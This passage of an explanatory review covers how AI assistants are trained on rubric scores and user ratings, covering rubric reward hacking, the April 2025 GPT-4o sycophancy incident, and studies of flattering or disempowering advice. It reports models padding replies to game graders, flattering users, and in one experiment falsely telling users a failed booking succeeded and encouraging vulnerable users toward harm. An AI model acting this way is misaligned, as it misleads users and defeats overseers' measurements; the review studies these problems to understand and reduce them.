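A better judge didn't solve that last problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three evaluators compare replies from the medical assistant trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those of the untrained model. The evaluators preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when they didn't. On a 7-point scale, the trained model's replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

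The rubrics help explain this reversal. About 90% of their weight went to things a reply should include, such as facts, disclaimers or formatting, and under 9% to errors it should avoid. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the assistant met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error-avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. Its replies also became nearly three times as long and contained more incorrect claims. HealthBench's own rubrics are less lopsided, with 76% for inclusion and 22.5% for avoiding errors.

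The comparison without rubrics was not entirely neutral, because the evaluators had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalises what the training had encouraged, so the 78.4% figure may overstate how often a judge with no instructions would prefer the untrained model. No physicians or patients compared the two sets of replies, and each training setup was run only once. Still, the fall in factual correctness is hard to dismiss, since all three evaluators found one.

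### Rewarding the words people used

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested an AI judge on a task closer to everyday conversation. A 3-billion-parameter model read part of a dialogue between two people and wrote the next line, which the researchers could compare with the original. The dialogues came from DailyDialog, a dataset of short written conversations about subjects such as work, school and illness.

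Gandhi and colleagues first checked possible criteria against human ratings of 50 samples. Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest judge they tried, correlated with people at only 0.34 on whether the line had the right intention and 0.35 on style. It correlated above 0.5 on similarity of meaning and on whether the line included all the information in the original. With 50 samples, a measured correlation of 0.34 is consistent with a true value from roughly 0.07 to 0.57, so the ranking of the criteria is uncertain. They dropped intention and style and trained on the other two, using a 3-billion-parameter judge because Claude was too expensive.

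The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model wrote out its thoughts first. But the model had learned to write long, overly polite replies, repeat what the other speaker had said, and offer several possible lines in parentheses. A long reply is more likely to include whatever the original contained, and neither criterion directly penalised the extra material. Adding a reward for appropriate length led the model to other tricks. These tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, so a stronger judge might have reduced the problem.

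The alternative was to train the model to give a high probability to what the person had actually written. Without written thoughts, this is ordinary imitation of the dataset. With them, the researchers maximised the right-hand side of

log E[p(y | x, z)] ≥ E[log p(y | x, z)]

where x is the conversation so far, y is the original next line, z is the model's written thought, and E is the average over the thoughts it might write. The left-hand side is the quantity they wanted to raise, but it is hard to optimise directly. Suppose the model writes one of two thoughts equally often, and the original line has a probability of 0.4 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The left side is log 0.25 = −1.39, and the right side is −1.61. If training makes the model write the first thought nine times in ten, the right side rises to −1.05. Thoughts therefore earn reward only if they help predict what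 the person wrote.

Two people then compared 100 lines from each model with the originals, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate line in each pair.

| Training | Average log-probability of the original line | Win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, with thoughts | −10.2 | 0% |
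| Imitation | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Imitation, with thoughts | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The human choices are better evidence than the probabilities, because the imitation methods trained on the probabilities, and in those choices the judge-trained models didn't win a single comparison. The difference between the two imitation methods is too small to mean much with 100 samples.

This result seems to contradict the earlier table, where imitating expert answers gave the lowest HealthBench score, but the two experiments rewarded different things. Gandhi and colleagues asked people which line sounded right in a conversation, while Gunjal and colleagues counted how many listed points a medical answer covered. Imitation also needs good examples. A model trained on what friends say to someone thinking of leaving their job would sound natural, but its advice would probably be no better than the friends' advice.

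### Items on which judges disagree

Combining several AI judges can make grading more reliable, but their overall agreement can be a misleading guide to their accuracy on the cases where they disagree. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, had six AI judges check whether sources cited in a long report were relevant and whether they supported the claims. The judges disagreed on 378 of 1,248 decisions, and a human reviewer settled those. None of the six reliably matched the reviewer on the disputed decisions, with agreement ranging from 38% to 85% on relevance and from 43% to 67% on factual support.

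Leung and colleagues also tested eight judges, two of them from the original six, on all the decisions and separately on the disputed ones. All eight did worse on relevance in the disputed cases. On factual support, three improved, and the judges' ranking changed considerably. A judge's overall score is therefore a poor guide to its performance on difficult items, at least in this one report, which was deliberately filled with errors.

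Many of the relevance disputes arose because the instructions covered both whether the source was on topic and whether it supported the claim, even though support was supposed to be a separate criterion. Judges disagreed about on-topic sources that contradicted the claim. For these cases, rewriting the instructions would probably help more than adding judges.

### Whether criteria can be checked, and whether they are enough

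One argument for rubrics is that people can inspect them. Gunjal and colleagues call them transparent and interpretable, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, argues that dividing quality into criteria lets people verify replies where no answer key exists. The overlap that Leung and colleagues found supports the claim that rubrics are transparent and interpretable, since anyone could find it by reading two short prompts. The calculation that 90% of the weight in a set of rubrics rewarded inclusion also supports this claim.

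Published rubrics can have problems too. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrased pitfalls positively, so that avoiding the fault earns points. But one pitfall in their medical data reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. If the judge took that literally, a reply would earn credit for leaving the risks out. One example can't show how common this is. It may be relevant that removing all pitfall criteria made no difference to the HealthBench score in one of their tests. They attribute this to the difficulty of anticipating a model's likely faults.

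The implicit reward, where the judge weighs the list of criteria in its own way, did better than explicit addition. However, explicit addition shows exactly how each criterion affected the score, whereas a developer using the implicit version can read the criteria but can't see how much each one counted.

Critics argue that a list of criteria captures what its writer can name in advance, and that a good reply often depends on something else. Zheng and colleagues provide some unexpected evidence for this. Physicians answered 285 of their cases, and other physicians graded the answers, which met only 10 of the 30 criteria on average. The 11 AI models tested met between 40% and 52% across the full set of cases, even though the GPT-5.1 grader was stricter than the physicians. The models may have given better advice, or the physicians may have been in a hurry. But a physician might also leave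 out 20 points because the patient doesn't need them, and this judgement would lower the score on a rubric that counts coverage. Such omissions would also explain why imitating expert answers produced such a low rubric score.

Other results show that rubrics can capture some context. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general ones, such as being concise and accurate. In *ClinConsensus*, the models met 60.2% of widely shared criteria, such as including a disclaimer, but only 38.8% of case-specific ones. Even so, in cases where a reply could meet ten criteria through general points alone, only about 1% of the replies that met ten had no case-specific content. These figures come from testing finished models, though, and training on the same rubric would increase the incentive to meet the easy criteria.

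Several groups are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a judge known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at each training step, while *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts. Dropping criteria can't add one that the rubric lacks, such as a warning about aspirin. Repairing the rubric could, if a person or model identifies the omission.

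Such a list is harder to write for personal advice than for medicine. A rubric for advising someone who is thinking of leaving their job could reward asking about savings and penalise praising the plan without giving a reason. But two sensible advisers may disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a single list would treat one of them as wrong. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge medical urgency, separates the cases on which physicians disagree instead of assigning each a single correct answer. A reward for advice could similarly give equal scores to replies that take either side, as long as both ask about the facts that would decide between the two sides. A grader can't observe whether the person can then act on the reply, so researchers have to test that with users (see "Trials that measured what users understood or gained").

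## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In April 2025 OpenAI added those ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and released the result as a routine update. The new version's replies were so flattering that the company began withdrawing it within four days.

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to the company, the updated model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them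 towards impulsive actions.

### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published within days of the rollback, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer report of 2 May explained that the update had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes the new thumbs reward probably made the shift larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

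OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes only that the changes "may have played a part". Repeating the training without the thumbs reward would directly test whether the flattery disappears, but neither report describes such a run. Neither report identifies the primary signal, either. OpenAI's explanation deserves some weight because its staff could examine the training, but the common summary that thumbs-up data caused the incident is more definite than anything the company wrote.

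### How an added reward can reverse a choice

The simplest way to combine several reward signals is to multiply each by a weight and add the results. In an invented example, a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank reply leads by 0.2 on the main signal and trails by 0.4 on thumbs feedback, so the flattering reply gets the higher total once the thumbs weight exceeds half the main weight.

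The last column below shows what training would do to an assistant that initially flatters 10% of the time. With the KL penalty described earlier, ideal training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here β is 0.05 and the main weight is 1.

| Thumbs weight | Frank reply's reward | Flattering reply's reward | Flattering share after training |
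|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 1.175 | 1.275 | 45% |
| 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.50 | 86% |

Half the main weight is a lot for an added signal, but the threshold is lower when the main signal scores the two replies more closely. If those scores were 0.62 and 0.60, a thumbs weight above 0.05 would be enough. I suspect such close scores are common in advice, where a reward model often has little basis for ranking one sensible-sounding reply over another.

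The example also shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. With a thumbs weight of 0.3, the frank reply still scores higher, 0.95 to 0.87. If some other change lowers its main score from 0.8 to 0.7 and there is no thumbs reward, it also scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6. A developer who tested each change separately would have approved both, but with both changes the frank reply scores lower, 0.85 to 0.87.

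### Why the checks missed it

Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, looked generally good, but none of those that counted towards the launch decision measured sycophancy. The company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to cause harm, not with people seeking praise for a bad business plan.

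OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their behaviour with that of users on the old one. The comparison covered thumbs ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. Users seemed to like the new model. But the training had rewarded replies that earn a thumbs-up, so a better thumbs rating showed mainly that the training had worked.

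A larger sample of users would not have fixed this, because it reduces chance error but not a liking for flattery that users share. OpenAI would have been more certain that people preferred the new model, but would not have learned whether it gave them better advice.

Staff did the remaining check by talking to the model, as they do with each new one. Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the update's good test results and launched it. The programmer Simon Willison called this decision the biggest miss of the episode.

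In hindsight the testers were right. Neither report covers how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, which anyone would need to know before letting such impressions decide a launch. Still, the testers' impressions deserved more weight here than their record alone would justify, because theirs was the only one of these checks that didn't depend on a fixed set of tests or on users' immediate approval.

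### Agreement in older preference data

Researchers had found a preference for agreement in training data well before the incident. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, then fitted a statistical model to predict from these comparisons which reply the person had preferred. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

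Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of whether a reply won, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimisation can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 56% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.24. With the settings of the table above, that gap would raise the share of flattering replies from 10% to 93% if nothing else distinguished the replies.

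In practice they also differ in other ways, and optimisation had mixed results. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies adopted users' wrong answers and repeated their mistakes less often than before. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what users said they liked.

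They also wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who were judging replies to other people's misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Some of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be difficulty in telling which reply is true.

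Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so it was unclear how much of the problem came from earlier stages. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every model after it. Post-training includes imitation of example conversations as well as preference rewards, so this finding alone doesn't show that raters caused the tendency.

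### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, directly tested training on thumbs ratings, using language models to simulate the users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings. They repeated this until the reward stopped rising.

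Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or act violently. In a travel-booking task, users tended to react badly when told that a technical error had made their booking fail, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

In those runs, every simulated user gave feedback that a model could exploit. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users give such feedback, with background details suggesting that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It could distinguish them because it received each user's background before replying, whereas a model in training usually has no information about the hired rater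 who will judge its answer.

Standard tests would not have caught this. The model trained on feedback from a user pool that was 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. An A/B test based on average ratings would also have missed it, because the vulnerable users were pleased too. People noticed the problem with the GPT-4o update within days, partly because its flattery was so widespread.

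Williams and colleagues tried to repair the training in two ways. Mixing in safety data improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

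The experiment had no real participants. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They concede that one setting, in which users who took harmful actions always had a good experience, was unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do if a few users give such ratings, but not how many real users give them.

### The condition for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a reward increases sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and divide the possible replies into those that agree with it and those that correct it. If p is the share of agreeing replies before training, the ideal form of KL-penalised training changes that share by

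p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing replies, M₀ is the same average over the correcting ones, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement therefore increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. In the more general version, the condition is a positive covariance, among the original model's replies, between how far a reply agrees and its e^(r/β).

When training is light, agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With heavier training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. For example, suppose corrections always score 0.2, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 1. Corrections then average 0.2 and agreeing replies average 0.1. If agreement starts at 10%, light training with β = 1 lowers it slightly, to 9.6%. Heavier training with β = 0.25 raises it to 24%, because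 it gives much more weight to the few agreeing replies that score 1.

The factor p(1 − p) means that training changes little if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief. Here p should be the probability that the model agrees after the user objects, because its confidence in an answer can be high when first asked and much lower after an objection. Yao and colleagues found that if a user objects and suggests a different answer, most post-trained models are just as likely to abandon a high-confidence answer as a low-confidence one, so a model may not be safe even on facts it ordinarily gets right.

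The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data, its sign depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins, so agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still get the lower reward. For example, if they win 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison and 1% of the time in a tenth, their average log-odds are slightly below zero, and correction gets the higher reward. A few raters' strong objections to blatant flattery can therefore offset a widespread mild liking for it.

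To see how often real rewards favour agreement, they added a user's wrong belief or objection to factual questions and had a language model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from larger samples made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. The correcting replies therefore scored higher on average on most prompts, which is consistent with the mixed results for Claude 2.

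Shapira and colleagues also worry about people rating replies to their own prompts, and they expect training on such ratings to produce more sycophancy. They did not test this conjecture, but it applies directly to thumbs ratings. It may also apply to the HH-RLHF data, because the raters were the ones talking to the models, as Williams and colleagues point out.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty is β·ln(M₁/M₀), or zero if that is negative. In the invented table, a thumbs weight of 0.75 gives the flattering reply an advantage of 0.1, so the penalty is 0.1 and the flattering share stays at 10%. They prove that, among all models no more sycophantic than the original, the model trained with this penalty is closest to the one uncorrected training would have produced. Because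 a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, they also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts.

This prevents an increase but leaves the original 10% in place. It also requires a detector that can tell agreement from neutrality, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. The analysis of the correction is only theoretical, though it cites earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

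The penalty has a more basic problem with advice. It applies only where the user's belief is false, so someone has to know that the belief is false. When a person says they should leave their job, agreeing may be sycophantic or correct. Penalising every agreement would teach the assistant to disagree with people who are right.

### What OpenAI promised and measured

After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. Long-term satisfaction should be harder to win with flattery than an immediate thumbs-up, but it still measures how people feel about the advice.

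OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, describes a more direct remedy. The company scored replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use and used the score as a training reward. On its fixed test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying ones.

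The improvement was measured against the GPT-4o that remained in service, so the easily beaten April version did not inflate it. The fixed test is weaker evidence than the measurements on real traffic, because it may share its definition of sycophancy with the training reward. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, raises the concern that penalising obvious sycophancy will eventually produce a kind that people don't notice. The booking assistant that switched from lying to gentle discouragement is a small example of how that could happen.

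OpenAI's later publications deal more with users' distress and dependence. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke the company's policies less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in long conversations with simulated users about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. These tests can reveal problems that build up over many messages, but an assistant could pass them and still praise a business plan that would lose money.

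### Whether sycophancy has fallen

Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, cites two independent studies that also suggest OpenAI's models have improved. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

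Other recent findings are less encouraging. Gubailovsky's Russian news article *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* mentions a report by UNESCO and University College London, in which models had accurate information about climate change but quickly abandoned it when users objected. In the journalist's informal test, ChatGPT conceded too much at first, then held to the scientific consensus as the false claims continued, and apologised for being "too defensive" when threatened with the loss of a customer.

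These results can all be right, because they measure different behaviour in different models. A model may have stopped endorsing delusions but still back down when a user disputes a fact. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research, identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy, and reported that current studies don't evaluate whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. The best-supported conclusion seems to be that the crude flattery of April 2025 has become much rarer in OpenAI's models. It is still unclear whether assistants in general now agree with people less often.

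### What user feedback is good for

OpenAI still described the thumbs signal as often useful, because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". It was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend when it recognised the problem. According to the GPT-5 system card, the company continues to train the router that selects a model for each request, partly on users' preferences and on when they switch models.

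A thumbs-down can be good evidence of a fault even if most faults never receive one. Suppose that 10% of replies are faulty, and that users press thumbs-down on 5% of the faulty replies and 0.2% of the sound ones. About 74% of the thumbs-downs would mark a fault, but 95% of the faults would go unmarked. Training a model simply to avoid thumbs-downs would reward it for replacing faults that users mark with faults they usually don't, such as flattery.

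Using the ratings to find faults carries less risk than using them as a reward. For the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI collected conversations in which users had reported a factual error and tested whether the new model repeated that error or made any other. OpenAI used the complaints to choose which conversations to test, not to score the new model. This works for mistakes that users notice and dislike, but not for bad advice that they welcome, which researchers looked for in ratings from Claude.ai (see "High ratings for advice that may harm the user").

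## High ratings for advice that may harm the user

Two studies from early 2026 looked for advice that people like but that may leave them worse off. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues) examined real conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, and the thumbs ratings that some users gave. The ratings showed what people liked, but not how the same people would have rated a different reply. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues) made this comparison in experiments that gave some people flattering advice about a conflict and others critical advice.

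### Beliefs, judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a conversation disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgements away from what they really value, or leads them to act against their values. In its summary of the research, Anthropic gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit their job. Claude might give them a false idea of which other roles would suit them. It might lead them to put pay and titles ahead of the creative work they care about. Or it might write a cover letter that stresses qualifications they feel unsure of, and they send the letter unchanged.

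A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning features of a conversation that make such harm possible.

- Reality distortion potential covers replies that could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a suspicion without evidence.
- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user leaves moral questions to the assistant, such as whether they are a good person.
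- Action distortion potential means that the user has the assistant make decisions or write messages that ought to reflect the user's own values.

A relationship can have the potential for harm without causing any. Patients depend on their doctor to explain their illness and prescribe for it, which creates the same potential even if the doctor never abuses that dependence.

### How common the patterns were

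To estimate how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations where these patterns were unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each pattern. In conversations rated moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

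| Pattern | Severe | Moderate or severe | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 | none found |
| Outsourced actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Replies that could distort users' beliefs mostly agreed with what the user already thought and rarely invented facts. Users had usually asked for the verdict or script, and most accepted it with little argument.

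A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, the forum post announcing the study, suspected that rates this low could come from the classifier misreading harmless conversations. The objection is reasonable, because if 1 in 2,000 conversations were truly severe and the classifier found them all but also wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 of the others, about half of its "severe" labels would be wrong. The researchers checked the classifier against human labels, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. But this measure counts "moderate" as agreeing with "mild", and the boundary between those two levels decides whether a conversation appears in the third column.

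### How users rated these conversations

The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions between late 2024 and late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues ran the same classifier on them and calculated the share rated thumbs-up. For all three patterns, this share was higher than the baseline in conversations with moderate or severe potential. The result was similar across subject areas, so it is not just because people rate personal conversations more generously than coding help.

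Where there were signs of actual harm, ratings were still above the baseline when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, but well below it when users had delegated a value judgement or an action.

This is probably because people can only mark down harm they notice. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message written by Claude and gets blocked knows that it went badly. Some users in the December sample wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. But someone who wrongly believes that their colleagues are spying on them thinks they have discovered the truth. Users with such beliefs sent confrontational messages and ended relationships, and most gave no sign of regret. If a developer asked for ratings a week later, they would probably reflect regret about messages but could still miss the false beliefs.

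Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified harm. Regret was one of the main signs that a delegated judgement or action had gone wrong, and a person who has just expressed regret is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", so a difference in ratings was to be expected. The high ratings for false beliefs still matter, because a developer who used them as a reward would reinforce the replies that misled people.

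Regret was also too rare to change the average approval rate much. In the December sample, about 2% of conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential showed signs of actual harm. Even if all of those users had switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the group's approval rate would have dropped by only 2 percentage points. Other users may have regretted their actions without returning to the chat to say so.

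The finding that users approve of potentially disempowering conversations has weaknesses too. People choose whether to rate, and Anthropic notes that they are more likely to when a conversation stands out as very good or very bad. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user might have liked the sympathy and ignored the advice. Many of the flagged conversations ran to dozens of exchanges, and users who disliked the replies may have left earlier. The classifier also read the users' messages, so if it took an enthusiastic "perfect" as a sign that someone was handing over their judgement, it would have selected for pleased users. Nobody knows how these people would have rated a reply that encouraged them to decide for themselves.

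### What a reward model preferred

Thumbs-up ratings change an assistant's behaviour only if the developer trains on them, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations ending with a message that invited a disempowering reply, such as a claim to confirm or a request to be told what to do. They instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to give such replies, had it answer each conversation ten times, and kept the 360 prompts that most often led to disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 ordinary replies to each of these prompts, and an AI grader marked which ones supported disempowerment. Finally, the researchers ran best-of-n with the reward model for increasing n.

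For comparison, the researchers used one artificial selector that avoided disempowering replies whenever it could and another that chose them whenever it could. Suppose that 30% of the replies to a prompt are disempowering. Given four replies, the first selector would pick a disempowering one 0.8% of the time, and the second 76% of the time. A reward model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would stay at 30%. The real reward model was much like this, and its rate did not change substantially as the number of samples grew.

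This result is less worrying than the thumbs ratings, which would have rewarded the disempowering replies. But relying on this reward model alone would leave such replies about as common as before. The reward model could also favor disempowering replies on some prompts and disfavor them on others, which the average would not show. Because the researchers chose prompts meant to provoke problematic replies, the result may not apply to ordinary requests.

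The grader was unreliable as well. It sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, or on replies with identical advice when one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Sharma and colleagues conclude that the true effect may be smaller than they measured, but random grading errors would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. The added phrase is a bigger problem if a developer uses such a grader to train an assistant, because the assistant could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

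### How often models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues first compared the responses of 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, with human judgements. The models responded to 3,027 general requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They also responded to 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The readers had decided against the poster in all 2,000 cases.

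An AI judge marked whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned. The endorsement rate is

affirming replies / (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

and leaves out replies that took no explicit side. On the general requests, people had a rate of 39%, and the paper puts the models 48% higher. This seems to mean percentage points, which would make their rate about 87%, because the chart labels each model with its difference from the human rate. The models affirmed the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and the user in 47% of the harmful ones.

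The 47% endorsement rate for harmful acts covers only the statements on which a model took an explicit side. A typical model did so on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements, so it endorsed about one in ten of all the statements.

The human rate on the Reddit posts was 0% because the researchers chose only posts where readers had sided against the poster. Any adviser who sometimes disagreed with those readers would score above zero, even one who was as likely to be too harsh as too lenient. Adding posts where readers had sided with the poster would show whether the models are biased towards the user or just inconsistent. The models also affirmed users far more often than people did on the general requests, which don't have this problem.

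### What flattering advice changed

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them (studies 2a and 2b), people imagined themselves in one of four Reddit conflicts, as the person whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. They didn't know about this judgement. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the behaviour or criticised it, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. In the third (study 3), 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that was either flattering or critical. The flattering version affirmed people about as often as leading commercial systems do.

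The table shows how much higher or lower the average answer was with the flattering version, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | Study 2a, imagined conflict | Study 2b, imagined conflict | Study 3, own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far were you in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Would you apologise or try to repair things? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| How good was the reply? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
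| Would you come back for similar advice? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effect on repair was smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. The reported 10% reduction implies that willingness fell from roughly 4.9 to 4.4, so the average participant still leaned towards making peace. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after flattering advice. The flattering replies were less likely to consider the other person's perspective, which may partly explain the difference.

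Nobody saw both versions, so the "preference" for flattery is a difference between the ratings of two groups. In study 3, the confidence interval for quality implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 in the ratings. If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen flattering conversation would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen critical one about 59% of the time. This advantage is modest, but training could amplify it, as with the small preference for agreement in Anthropic's older data.

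The comparison had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues say that participants often took neutral replies as tacit approval, which suggests that a developer can't avoid the problem just by having the assistant not take sides.

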